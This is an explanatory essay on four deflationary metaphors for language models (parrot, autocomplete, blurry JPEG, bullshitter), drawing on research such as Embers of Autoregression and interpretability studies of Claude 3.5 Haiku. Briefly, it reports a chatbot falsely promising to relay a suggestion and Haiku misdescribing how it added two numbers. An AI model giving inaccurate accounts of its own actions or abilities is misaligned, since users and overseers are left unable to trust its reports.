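# Parrot, autocomplete, blurry JPEG and bullshitter: deflationary metaphors for language models

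## Language models and the four images

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word is for any stretch of text. Large language models run ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and its competitors. These systems hold conversations, translate, and write essays and computer code fluently enough that some people have declared that machines now have human-like intelligence. Others have responded with comparisons meant to show that the systems are less than they appear. Four remain in common use: the parrot, autocomplete on steroids, the blurry JPEG of the web, and the bullshitter. The slogan "mere statistics" often accompanies them.

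These descriptions are deflationary, meaning that they explain a system as simpler or less capable than it looks. Each of the four images is based on something real about how language models work or how their makers built them, and each suggests a conclusion about what the models cannot do. That conclusion can be wrong even when the image is accurate, and recognizing when this happens takes some knowledge of how the models work.

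### How a chatbot answers a question

When a user types "What is the capital of Australia?" into a chatbot, software first splits the question into tokens, the units that a language model processes and generates. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Common words are usually one token each, so this question is about seven tokens, counting the question mark, while an unusual surname may take four or five.

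The model itself is a very large mathematical function. Its input is the sequence of tokens so far. Its output is a list with one probability for every token in its vocabulary, all of them adding up to 1. In symbols the list gives P(next token | all tokens so far), and statisticians call it a probability distribution. Say the reply has got as far as "The capital of Australia is". The distribution might now put 0.70 on "Canberra" and 0.15 on "Sydney", with the remaining 0.15 spread thinly over everything else. (These are made-up numbers for the sake of the example.)

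The software produces text by sampling from the distribution. It draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the function again on the longer sequence. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. Operators can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature, T, which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the odds of Canberra against Sydney are a little under 5 to 1, and Sydney comes up in three replies out of twenty. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, and the odds rise to about 22 to 1. A model can therefore give a wrong answer even when it assigns the right one the highest probability.

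The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and compares its distribution at every position with the token that comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If a web page continues with "Canberra" and the model gave it a probability of 0.20, the penalty is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61; at 0.50, it would be about 0.69. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside the function, to lower the penalty, and moves on to the next stretch of text.

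OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the early model GPT-2, describes the model as trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It also reports that GPT-2 showed rudimentary reading comprehension, translation and summarization, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically for any of these tasks. Much of the later disagreement over the four images is about whether to emphasize the training task or these abilities.

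The word "pretraining" confused legal scholars at a 2023 workshop on AI and law, who took it to mean preparing data before any training began (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*). Pretraining is actual training, and it produces a base model.

Given the question about Australia, a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Canada?", because on the web one quiz question often follows another. This is a sensible guess about how such a page continues, but it doesn't answer the question.

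Developers close the gap with post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They usually begin by training the model on sample conversations in which a question gets a helpful reply, using the same next-token penalty as before. They often follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model produces two or more replies to the same question, such as "Canberra" and a chatty paragraph about Sydney, and people mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such judgments to train a second model to predict which replies people will like. Its predictions serve as a reward, making replies that score well more probable and replies that score badly less probable. People usually prefer the true answer to a question about capitals, but they may prefer a false one when they don't know the answer. In newer systems, developers also reward answers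 that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests.

After post-training, the model still outputs a distribution over next tokens, and the sampling loop is the same. But the probabilities no longer estimate how a typical web page would continue, because the rewards have shifted them toward certain kinds of reply. Cooper and colleagues draw a related distinction between the *objective*, the mathematical function a developer uses in training, and the *goal*, the behaviour the developer wants but cannot express mathematically. The pretraining objective rewards a model for producing text similar to its training data, even though reproducing that data was never the goal.

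The chatbot on the user's screen is a product built around the language model. It typically puts the operator's instructions before the user's question, adds markers to show whose turn it is, and may filter the output or look things up. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a guide for lay readers, distinguish the model from the products that companies build on it, and both from the behaviours that people attribute to those products. The distinction is useful here because the four images apply at different levels. Autocomplete describes the sampling loop, "blurry JPEG" describes what the parameters retain of the training text, and the parrot concerns what that text lacked. The bullshitter best fits the training objective, which doesn't include truth.

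### Who coined the images, and for what

The parrot is the oldest of the four images with a clearly documented origin. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, defined a language model as a system "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. Older models had predicted each word from about five preceding words at most. The newer ones could stay on topic for paragraphs, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues worried that readers would take such text as coming from someone who meant it and could answer for it. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, confirmed to the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole that the phrase was hers (O'Toole, 2022, *Phrase*). The paper's focus on generated text was something of a forecast. In an interview published as Bender, Costello and colleagues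 (2025), *Unsafe AI for Education*, she recalled that in late 2020 most language models were still parts of larger systems, for instance ranking candidate transcriptions of speech, and that she and her coauthors felt "on thin ice" in writing about generated text at all.

It is unclear who first called a language model "autocomplete on steroids" or "glorified autocomplete", and the phrases are obvious enough that several people may have come up with them independently. The comparison was almost literal at first. A phone keyboard contains a small language model that, in an example from Illumin, an engineering magazine at the University of Southern California, ranks "good job" above "good hob" when a tap lands between two keys. In the blog post *Fun with GPT-3* (July 2020), a programmer mentioned a year of happily using TabNine, a tool that ran on GPT-2 and completed whole lines of code. "Autocomplete"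 described what TabNine did and wasn't meant to belittle it. *What's The Big Deal About GPT-3*, an explainer from the start-up investor PSL, also used the smartphone feature as a friendly introduction.

By 2023, people were using "autocomplete" dismissively. In The Cleverest's *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023), the blogger conceded that large language models might yet lead to more general intelligence, "but now, in 2023," they were basically spicy autocomplete. The evidence was a chat in which GPT-3 claimed to have a team of developers behind it, agreed that the team should hire journalists, and promised to pass the suggestion on, which it had no means of doing. The autocomplete image explains the empty promise, because a promise is what usually comes next at that point in a polite conversation.

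In the same year, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG in the *New Yorker*. *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a link post of 9 February by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), summarizes the idea that ChatGPT resembles a lossy compression of the web, a copy that saves space by discarding detail, and fills the gaps with plausible interpolation. Serrano and colleagues list bureaucracies, markets and demons among the many other metaphors in popular writing at the time, and decline to add another.

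Writers began calling ChatGPT a bullshitter within days of its release. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had used "bullshit" for speech that aims to persuade without regard for truth, and in early December 2022 the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2022), in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, applied the word to a system trained to produce plausible text. They advised against using the chatbot for health questions or for learning, because a user who does not already know the answer cannot tell the good replies from the bad ones. They recommended it where the user can check the result, as in debugging; where truth does not matter, as in fiction; and where the training data contain a hidden source of truth, as in translation. The journalist Clive Thompson used the word in a headline that same week, and *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine* (Malik, 2022), a column for the *Observer*, had "fluent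 bullshit" in its headline on 11 December. A month later a contributor to Crooked Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023) called ChatGPT a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense after it had invented publications under the contributor's name. Engineers call such fluent, confident falsehoods hallucinations.

In 2024, in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater turned the remark from a warning to users into a philosophical thesis about what the outputs are. They argue in their introduction, quoted in the blog post *MUST READ* (2024), that the programs cannot themselves be concerned with truth, and that their designers made them to produce text that looks "truth-apt", meaning that it has the form of something true or false.

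The linguist Mark Liberman made a typical "mere statistics" argument in the comments under *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, a Language Log post of December 2022. A reader had supposed that a language model must contain some internal model of what its sentences mean. Liberman replied that he was wrong. He said the systems are large networks of matrix products with simple non-linear steps in between, with no explicit model of meaning, and that they work entirely from patterns of co-occurrence. The word "explicit" matters here. Nobody programs a model of meaning into the network, but training may produce one anyway, and a list of the network's components does not settle whether it does.

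### What a metaphor carries over

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people think through metaphors, and the philosopher Donald Schön described this as carrying a frame over from one domain of experience to another. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) applies this tradition to ChatGPT and borrows a classroom example from the education researcher Dominik Lukeš. Teachers explain electric current as flowing water. The flow carries over well, but the wetness does not, and some pupils wonder how the water gets into the wires. Other features of current have no counterpart in water, so a teacher who wants to explain how electrons rub together and release energy needs a second metaphor, such as small balls.

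A metaphor used in this way is a rough model. It matches some features of a familiar thing with features of an unfamiliar one and drops the rest, but it doesn't specify which features match. Bender has had to clarify some of this for "stochastic parrot", her own coinage. In the 2025 interview she said that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, because actual parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. "Stochastic" means randomised according to a probability distribution, and was included to show that the repetition need not be word for word. One of her interviewers pointed out that the bird can also make the machine seem more capable than it is, by suggesting that it has a parrot's agency and awareness of the world.

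The other images also fit language models only in part. According to Google's description, quoted in Trott's *Could language models change language?*, search autocomplete reflects real searches by other people, weighted by language, location and the user's past queries. A chatbot also guesses what comes next, but it does not pick from a list of things people have already typed, and no user accepts or rejects each word. Frankfurt's bullshitter is a person who wants to persuade somebody, and it is debatable whether a program wants anything.

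Even technical terms need this treatment. Engineers speak of "memorization" when a model stores training text so that it can reproduce it word for word or nearly so. Unlike an actor memorizing a script, a model does not do this on purpose, as Cooper and colleagues point out, and the passages it memorizes are treated no differently in training from those it doesn't. They still defend imperfect metaphors, arguing that seeing where a metaphor fails can clarify one's thinking. But this requires someone to examine the metaphor, which rarely happens when it circulates as a one-line put-down.

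### "Does" and "only does"

Language models predict the next token, but it does not follow that they only predict the next token. The word "only" adds the claim that this operation is all there is to know about the system's abilities. A program could predict the tokens that follow "4,817 + 2,966 =" because it has stored this exact sum, because it has stored similar sums and guesses a nearby number, or because it carries out the addition. All three are prediction, but they lead the program to do very different things with a new pair of numbers. Saying that a model "only" predicts assumes one of these methods without evidence.

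Some writers accept these descriptions of language models without claiming that the models do only what is described. A contributor to Startwords' *Mapping Latent Spaces*, writing as a scholar of historical texts, is untroubled that a model stitches together linguistic forms, because historians have always found meaning in things that never had a single author with a clear purpose, such as nursery rhymes, ruins and political trends. Narayanan and Kapoor call ChatGPT a bullshit generator, but in the same essay they note that a language model did far better than chance when asked to judge its own answers, so some ability to tell truth from falsehood seemed to be a by-product of learning to sound convincing.

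Bender goes much further. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, the toy that gives random answers to any question. Taken literally, this is a prediction that anyone can quickly check, and it is false. The toy's answers do not depend on the question, so a chatbot that worked like it would name Canberra no more often when asked about Australia than when asked about Peru. "By chance" could also mean that nothing in the process is directed at truth, however often the result is true. In this sense, even a model that was right 99 times in 100 would be right by chance. No test of accuracy could then refute the claim, but for the same reason it gives a user no idea how accurate the next answer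 will be.

A chatbot that passes a difficult examination still produces its answers token by token from a probability distribution, so it is an easy mistake to treat a good mark as refuting that description. Failing the examination would not show that the chatbot does nothing more than this.

We can ask three questions about each image. Which mechanism does it name? What behaviour should we expect if it is a good guide? What would count against it? The third is the most demanding, because an image compatible with any observation cannot be used to predict what the technology will fail to do, though it may still express a philosophical position or a moral attitude toward the technology. The answers also depend on the system. The parrot described models that predate chatbots, and the blogger who wrote of "spicy autocomplete" dated the verdict to 2023. A base model, a chatbot trained with RLHF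 and a system trained on checkable answers can pass or fail the same test for different reasons.

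## Autocomplete: predicting the next token

A phone keyboard and a chatbot both assign probabilities to the next word, so the autocomplete metaphor describes a real mechanism. It also suggests that the chatbot relies on the same evidence as the keyboard, which is how often words follow one another. If so, language models would do well with familiar wording and badly with unfamiliar problems, and they would never look beyond the next word. Experiments partly confirm the prediction about familiar wording, but at least one commercial model does look further ahead.

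### The probability of a text

A model that gives a probability to each next token also gives one to any whole text. The chain rule of probability supplies the calculation, which multiplies the probability of each token given all the tokens before it:

P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

This equation holds for any sequence and requires no assumptions about language, so writing one token at a time does not in itself restrict what a system can write. A machine that had the exact probability of every possible novel could produce novels token by token with the same distribution as if it drew whole novels at once. Any weakness must come from errors in the system's probability estimates.

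Multiplying thousands of small numbers gives a vanishingly small one. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is one reason the pretraining penalty uses them. In base 2 the penalty comes out in bits: a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one that it gave 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. Suppose a three-token text gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.5. The whole text then has a probability of 0.0025 and costs 8.6 bits, or about 2.9 bits per token. The average penalty per token over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss. (The same number of bits measures how far the model could compress the text, which matters for the blurry JPEG.)

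The loss penalizes overconfidence as well as ignorance. Trott gives the example "She likes her coffee with cream and", where most people expect "sugar". If "sugar" follows in 90 texts out of 100 and "honey" in the other 10, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.47 bits. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a slightly lower loss on each "sugar" but a much higher loss on each "honey", so its average rises to 0.68. No other probabilities bring the average below 0.47, because some uncertainty remains however good the model is. Statisticians call this minimum the entropy of the text.

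### Why a table of sequences cannot scale

The simplest way to estimate the probabilities is to count. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, notes for a lecture to mathematicians, Williamson (2026) recounts how Claude Shannon did this by hand in 1948. Shannon opened a book at a random page, read until he met the word he had last written down, copied the word after it, and repeated this with another book. One of his samples begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the sentence as a whole is incoherent.

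A simple keyboard predicts the next word from a table of stored counts. It looks up the last two or three words and suggests the word that most often followed them. To use more context, it needs longer sequences in the table, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, 125 trillion triples and about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five. A training text of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10 trillion different five-token sequences, or about one in 30 billion of those possible. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in a million possible sequences made sense, there would be about 30,000 times as many sensible sequences as the text could hold.

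Even ordinary phrases can be missing from the text used to build a table of word counts. When Williamson wrote his notes, a Google search found no pages containing "tickled an echidna". A table of raw counts would give "echidna" a probability of zero after "tickled an", and the penalty for giving zero probability to a word that does appear is infinite. Engineers got around this by using shorter sequences whenever a longer one was missing, and such tables were useful for a long time. Williamson mentions one used in machine translation, with counts for over a billion five-word sequences from the web of 2006. But a table of five-word sequences can't take account of a question asked two paragraphs earlier.

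A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, computes its predictions without such a table. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. Attention layers in these blocks move information between positions, so the last vector can reflect anything earlier in the text. The network then converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to get similar vectors, so the network also learns something about tickling an echidna from text about tickling cats and babies.

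Larger transformers with more training text predict better, and they do so at a regular rate. Researchers have fitted the loss L to a formula in the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L∞ is the entropy of the text, and the other constants come from experiments. Both remaining terms shrink as N and D grow, so developers can estimate in advance how much a larger model will improve. Williamson notes that little theory explains where the formula or its exponents come from. The formula also doesn't specify what a network has to do internally to reduce the loss.

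### What good prediction can require

Williamson's answer starts from a proof in *Algebraic Geometry*, a graduate textbook by Robin Hartshorne, with one symbol hidden. The proof concerns a curve in space, and the sentence with the hidden symbol describes the points of the curve where a map has a technical property, "but not at" that symbol. Anyone used to mathematical prose can guess that the symbol stands for a point. The paragraph alone doesn't settle which point, but a reader who knows some geometry and has seen the previous page can be almost certain.

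If the proof has named five points, a reader who guesses evenly among them has a loss of 2.3 bits on the token, while a reader who follows the argument has a loss close to zero. Pretraining therefore favours any change to the network that helps it predict the right point, including one that amounts to following the geometry. Williamson concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from the If Anyone Builds It campaign, makes the same argument with an imagined interview with a physics professor. To predict the words after the student's question, a system has to predict what a physicist would answer.

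These examples show that predicting text can be as hard as the subject the text is about, but not that any existing model predicts that well. The loss is an average over all tokens, and few tokens depend on following a proof. If one token in 10,000 does, getting all of them right lowers the loss by only 0.0002 bits per token, so a model can have a very low loss and still guess at those tokens. A model may also fill in Hartshorne's missing symbol because it has memorized a popular textbook, so a fair test needs a proof that was not in the training text. The phrase "some sort of understanding" is also vague, and it leaves open whether a model represents meaning, which is the question behind the parrot metaphor.

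### Traces of next-word training

The best evidence for the autocomplete image comes from tasks in which the probability of the answer shouldn't matter. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system shaped by next-word prediction should do better on any task when the right answer is a likely piece of text. Autoregression means predicting each item in a sequence from those before it. One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical and no harder for a strange message than for an ordinary one. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

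The peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also reports that GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. GPT-4 also did better on familiar versions of a task. Internet forums hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and this cipher is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded a sentence correctly at a shift of 13, but at a shift of 12 it turned the same sentence into an unrelated warning about the apocalypse. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the researchers changed the numbers to 7/5 and 31.

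Bayes' rule explains the pattern. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). In a cipher with a known shift, only one message fits the coded letters, so P(input | output) is 1 for the right message and 0 for every other. P(output), how common the message is in ordinary text, should then have no effect. But if the network decodes a little unreliably, several messages remain possible. Suppose P(input | output) is effectively 0.6 for the right message and 0.2 for a wrong one that is ten times as common in ordinary text. The products are in the ratio 0.6 to 2, so the wrong message is more probable.

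McCoy and colleagues conclude only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. They mostly used plain prompts, which are fine for comparing easy and hard cases but would not be a fair test of the best a model can do. The results are also evidence against the cruder version of the autocomplete metaphor, because GPT-4 decoded some messages that nobody would ever write, and a table of word sequences could not decode a cipher at all.

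The effect shrank but did not disappear when OpenAI trained a model, o1, to reason in a hidden chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on a preview version of o1. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It now handled most rare tasks as well as common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters, though it used many more tokens on the second-letter version. When the researchers made a sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", it did better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

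They suggest that the chain of thought, which is itself generated text, may drift toward likely wording, or that the model may favour lines of reasoning that end in a plausible-looking answer. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes behaviour that fits the second explanation. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, decoded a shift cipher correctly but repeatedly questioned its answer because the output "does not make sense in English". When asked to encode a text, it wrote out correct intermediate steps and then gave a wrong final answer.

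More recent tests use familiar problems rather than likely strings. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes "unpuzzles", trivial versions of well-known puzzles, for which models often gave the solution to the original. All the models did better when the researchers moved the same easy problem to a different setting, so the wording caused at least some of the errors. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that advanced reasoning models fell back on standard solutions when given altered versions of famous problems. Telling a model directly that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi did not help, because the model treated the statement as a typo.

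The habit persists in 2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models genuine riddles and similar-sounding questions with no trick in them. The models responded as if there were a trick in 82.7% of trials with genuine riddles and 49.7% of trials with the other questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to the type of question in the large majority of cases, but each of the other eight models responded as if there were a trick in more than a third of the trials without one. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models did much worse on counterintuitive probability problems than on standard exercises, though many of the counterintuitive problems needed only elementary mathematics. Models that reasoned explicitly were generally less vulnerable.

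In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) returned to ciphers, but gave the models no evidence about the answer. They showed small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 random letters and asked which shift had produced them. All 26 answers were equally good, but each model had its own clear biases. This comes close to measuring the P(output) factor by itself, although only in small models.

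None of these newer tests repeats the comparison of likely and unlikely answers on the largest current models, so we don't know whether the 13% figure holds for today's chatbots. The pull toward familiar puzzles may also come partly from training after pretraining, when developers reward models for solving puzzles and competition problems. But the direction of the effect has held up since 2023, and errors still tend to look like something more common than the right answer.

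### The limit on computation per token

The autocomplete image also captures a limit on computation well. A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of blocks. Attention does more arithmetic when the text is longer, but the number of sequential steps per token is the same whether the question is "What is 2 + 2?" or one that would take a mathematician a week.

A language model could be given a list of numbered lines, each naming another line to go to next, and asked where it would be after 1,024 jumps from line 1. A model with 80 blocks cannot finish by making one jump per block. It could in principle take a shortcut by working out where two jumps lead from every line, then four, then eight, which would reach 1,024 in ten rounds. But longer chains need more rounds, and the number of blocks is fixed, so this method fails at some length if the model has to answer immediately.

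The limit applies to a single token, not a whole reply. If the model writes down the line number after every jump, each number becomes part of the input for the next pass, and the model can take as many steps as it has room to write. A chain of thought is useful partly because it stores intermediate results like this. A keyboard suggestion comes from a single pass, but a chatbot that writes several pages of working before it answers repeats the same operation thousands of times. Its failures without any working are therefore a poor guide to what it can do when it writes the steps out.

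In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models together answered 80.3% of 3,000 letter-counting questions correctly with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set to high. Two Claude models got everything right in both settings, so the task was too easy to reveal any limit in them. The test used only five different items. Lack of computation is probably not the only reason for the errors, because models receive tokens rather than letters, and a chain of thought lets them spell the word out first.

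### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

A language model can do a good deal of computation for each token, even though the number of steps is fixed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of this computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. The individual units of a neural network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. They labeled features by looking at the texts that activated them, so one might stand for Texas and another for words that rhyme with "it".

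For a given prompt, they then draw an attribution graph showing which features strengthen or weaken others between the input and the output. Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost the features in Haiku itself and check whether the output changes as predicted. When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph showed an intermediate step for Texas. The researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, and the answer became "Sacramento".

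The researchers used the same method to see how Haiku writes rhymes. Its prompt contained the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and find a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the carrot poem, changing these features had an effect only when the researchers did it at the line break.

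The researchers found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may sometimes write without planning, or the method may miss some plans. Planning does not seem unique to Haiku, though, since *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

Training on the next token can produce a plan for a word seven tokens away because looking ahead often helps predict the very next token. As a contributor to LessWrong's *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* points out, a model that is about to write "astronomer" does better if it works this out one word early, since English requires "an" before it rather than "a". Ordinary pretraining rewards this kind of planning. The rhyme experiment is therefore consistent with Haiku being a next-token predictor, and it shows that such predictors can plan,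 which few people would guess from using autocomplete on their phones.

Haiku added 36 and 59 using two pathways in parallel, a method that resembles neither autocomplete nor school arithmetic. One pathway estimated the answer as somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits, with features that act like a memorized table in which 6 plus 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The same last-digit features were also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the year of publication follows from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

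Haiku does more than retrieve a stored sum, because it uses the same parts for many different sums and in text with no plus sign, but it still relies on memorized pieces. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found 95, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way in the training text, but the network had used a different method. A model's description of its own method is therefore weak evidence for or against any of the four metaphors.

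Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The interventions are strong evidence that the mechanisms in these examples are real, but it is unknown how much of the model's ordinary behaviour works in a similar way.

### "Just" a next-token predictor

Philosophers disagree about whether it is enough to describe a network that plans rhymes and then outputs one token at a time as a next-token predictor. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that it isn't. They point out that if a chatbot is "really" only predicting tokens, one could equally insist that it is really only multiplying numbers. Most people stop at prediction because developers optimized the numbers for it. But developers then optimized the model for answering questions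 and giving advice, so by the same reasoning the description should include those functions.

They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, and when children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and developed it as a toy. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water, and although it is also popular as a lubricant, they seem never to have reformulated it for that purpose. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that Play-Doh has become a toy, while WD-40 remains a water displacer with other uses. They think post-training puts chatbots in the same position as Play-Doh. By this test, a base model is still just a next-token predictor, even when somebody uses it to answer questions.

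They also argue that reducing a model to next-token prediction leaves too much unexplained. A model trained on baseball can produce the names of good pitchers from the 1970s but not instructions for whisking an egg. "It predicts the next token" can't explain why, because it is equally true of a model trained on baking. They compare this to the "gene's eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection and so leaves out how whole genomes and organisms function. They say the corresponding higher level in a language model is the learned network of associations that makes a string of tokens into a sensible answer.

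A defender of the token-level description can reasonably reply that the two models differ because they learned to predict different texts, which is still an explanation in terms of prediction. They can add that the network of associations is how a transformer makes its predictions. The philosopher Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as their opponent, calls next-token prediction an engineering fact and does not use the description to belittle the systems. He finds it remarkable that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

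The best reply to Grzankowski and colleagues comes from *Embers of Autoregression*, published a year before their paper. McCoy and colleagues recommend thinking of a model as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems" rather than as a math problem solver. In Grzankowski and colleagues' terms, this treats the model as WD-40. The evidence for this view is that McCoy and colleagues used it to predict where models would make errors, and found errors there. For example, models do worse at decoding unlikely messages, which nobody would expect of a purpose-built decoder. A system can keep traits from its old function after it takes on a new one. McCoy and colleagues give the example of the human back, which evolved for walking on four legs and hurts on two.

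This reply shows that next-word training still matters, but not that it is all that matters. McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of the original study, and their paper on o1 says that a full analysis has to include every kind of optimization a system has gone through, a point on which Grzankowski and colleagues agree. Describing o1 as a "next-token predictor" helps explain why it made errors on unlikely messages, and its reward training helps explain why it made them less often than GPT-4.

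In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper argued that post-training makes chatbots more than next-token predictors. Some of her readers objected that post-training just adds extra layers on top of a next-token predictor. The blogger Scott Alexander responded to her article in February 2026 with a different argument, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*.

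Alexander replies that even the predictor underneath need not work by thinking about tokens. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. He argues that next-token prediction likewise shaped the network but does not describe what goes on inside it. His main example is another Anthropic study, which examined how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped patterns in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by rotating these patterns. Predicting a line break is literally a next-token task, but this method does not resemble looking up which token usually comes next.

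The distinction between the training task and the resulting mechanism is sound, and the rhyme and addition findings support it. Other parts of the essay are less secure. Alexander says that people are next-token predictors too, because the brain learns by predicting its sense data. This relies on predictive coding, an influential but not established theory of the brain, and he admits the parallel with language models is inexact. He also writes that at the level of thoughts both humans and AIs do "good, normal" mathematics, such as carrying the one. A model may well do this in a written chain of thought. But Haiku's explanation of its addition described carrying the one, while its internal computation combined a rough estimate with a last digit.

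The essay's title also separates job from species more sharply than the evidence allows. Alexander accepts that AI systems have strengths and weaknesses that come from their training history, but doesn't pursue the point. *Embers of Autoregression* uses the same comparison with evolution to predict those weaknesses. This is the more useful part of the comparison for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, because it shows which answers to check. These are answers where the correct text would be unusual, and answers to problems that differ from a famous one by a small but important change.

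## Parrot and mere statistics: form without meaning

The autocomplete metaphor is about how a language model produces text, while the parrot metaphor is about whether the text means anything to the model. Readers have taken the definition in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to mean either that models repeat stored strings or that they recombine word forms into new strings without reference to what the words mean.

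The repetition claim is false as a general description, and the 2021 paper didn't make it. Models do memorize some passages word for word, but a chatbot will also write a limerick about a dentist in Canberra who keeps echidnas, and most of its lines will exist nowhere else. The phrase "stochastic parrots" has since spread beyond the paper. In *Stochastic Parrots*, an essay published a little over five years later, Bender (2026) recalls following the phrase on social media, at first out of a linguist's interest in how a new coinage develops. Salvaggio (2026), a close reading of the original passage, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and mentions that Bender and her coauthor Margaret Mitchell both wrote updates on it in 2026.

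The recombination claim is more serious. It includes a prediction, which experiments can test, that models should fail when an instruction calls for unusual combinations of words, because they rely on which words usually go together. It also includes the philosophical thesis that even a model that got everything right would not understand any of it. This thesis depends on an argument that Bender published a year before the parrot paper.

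### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

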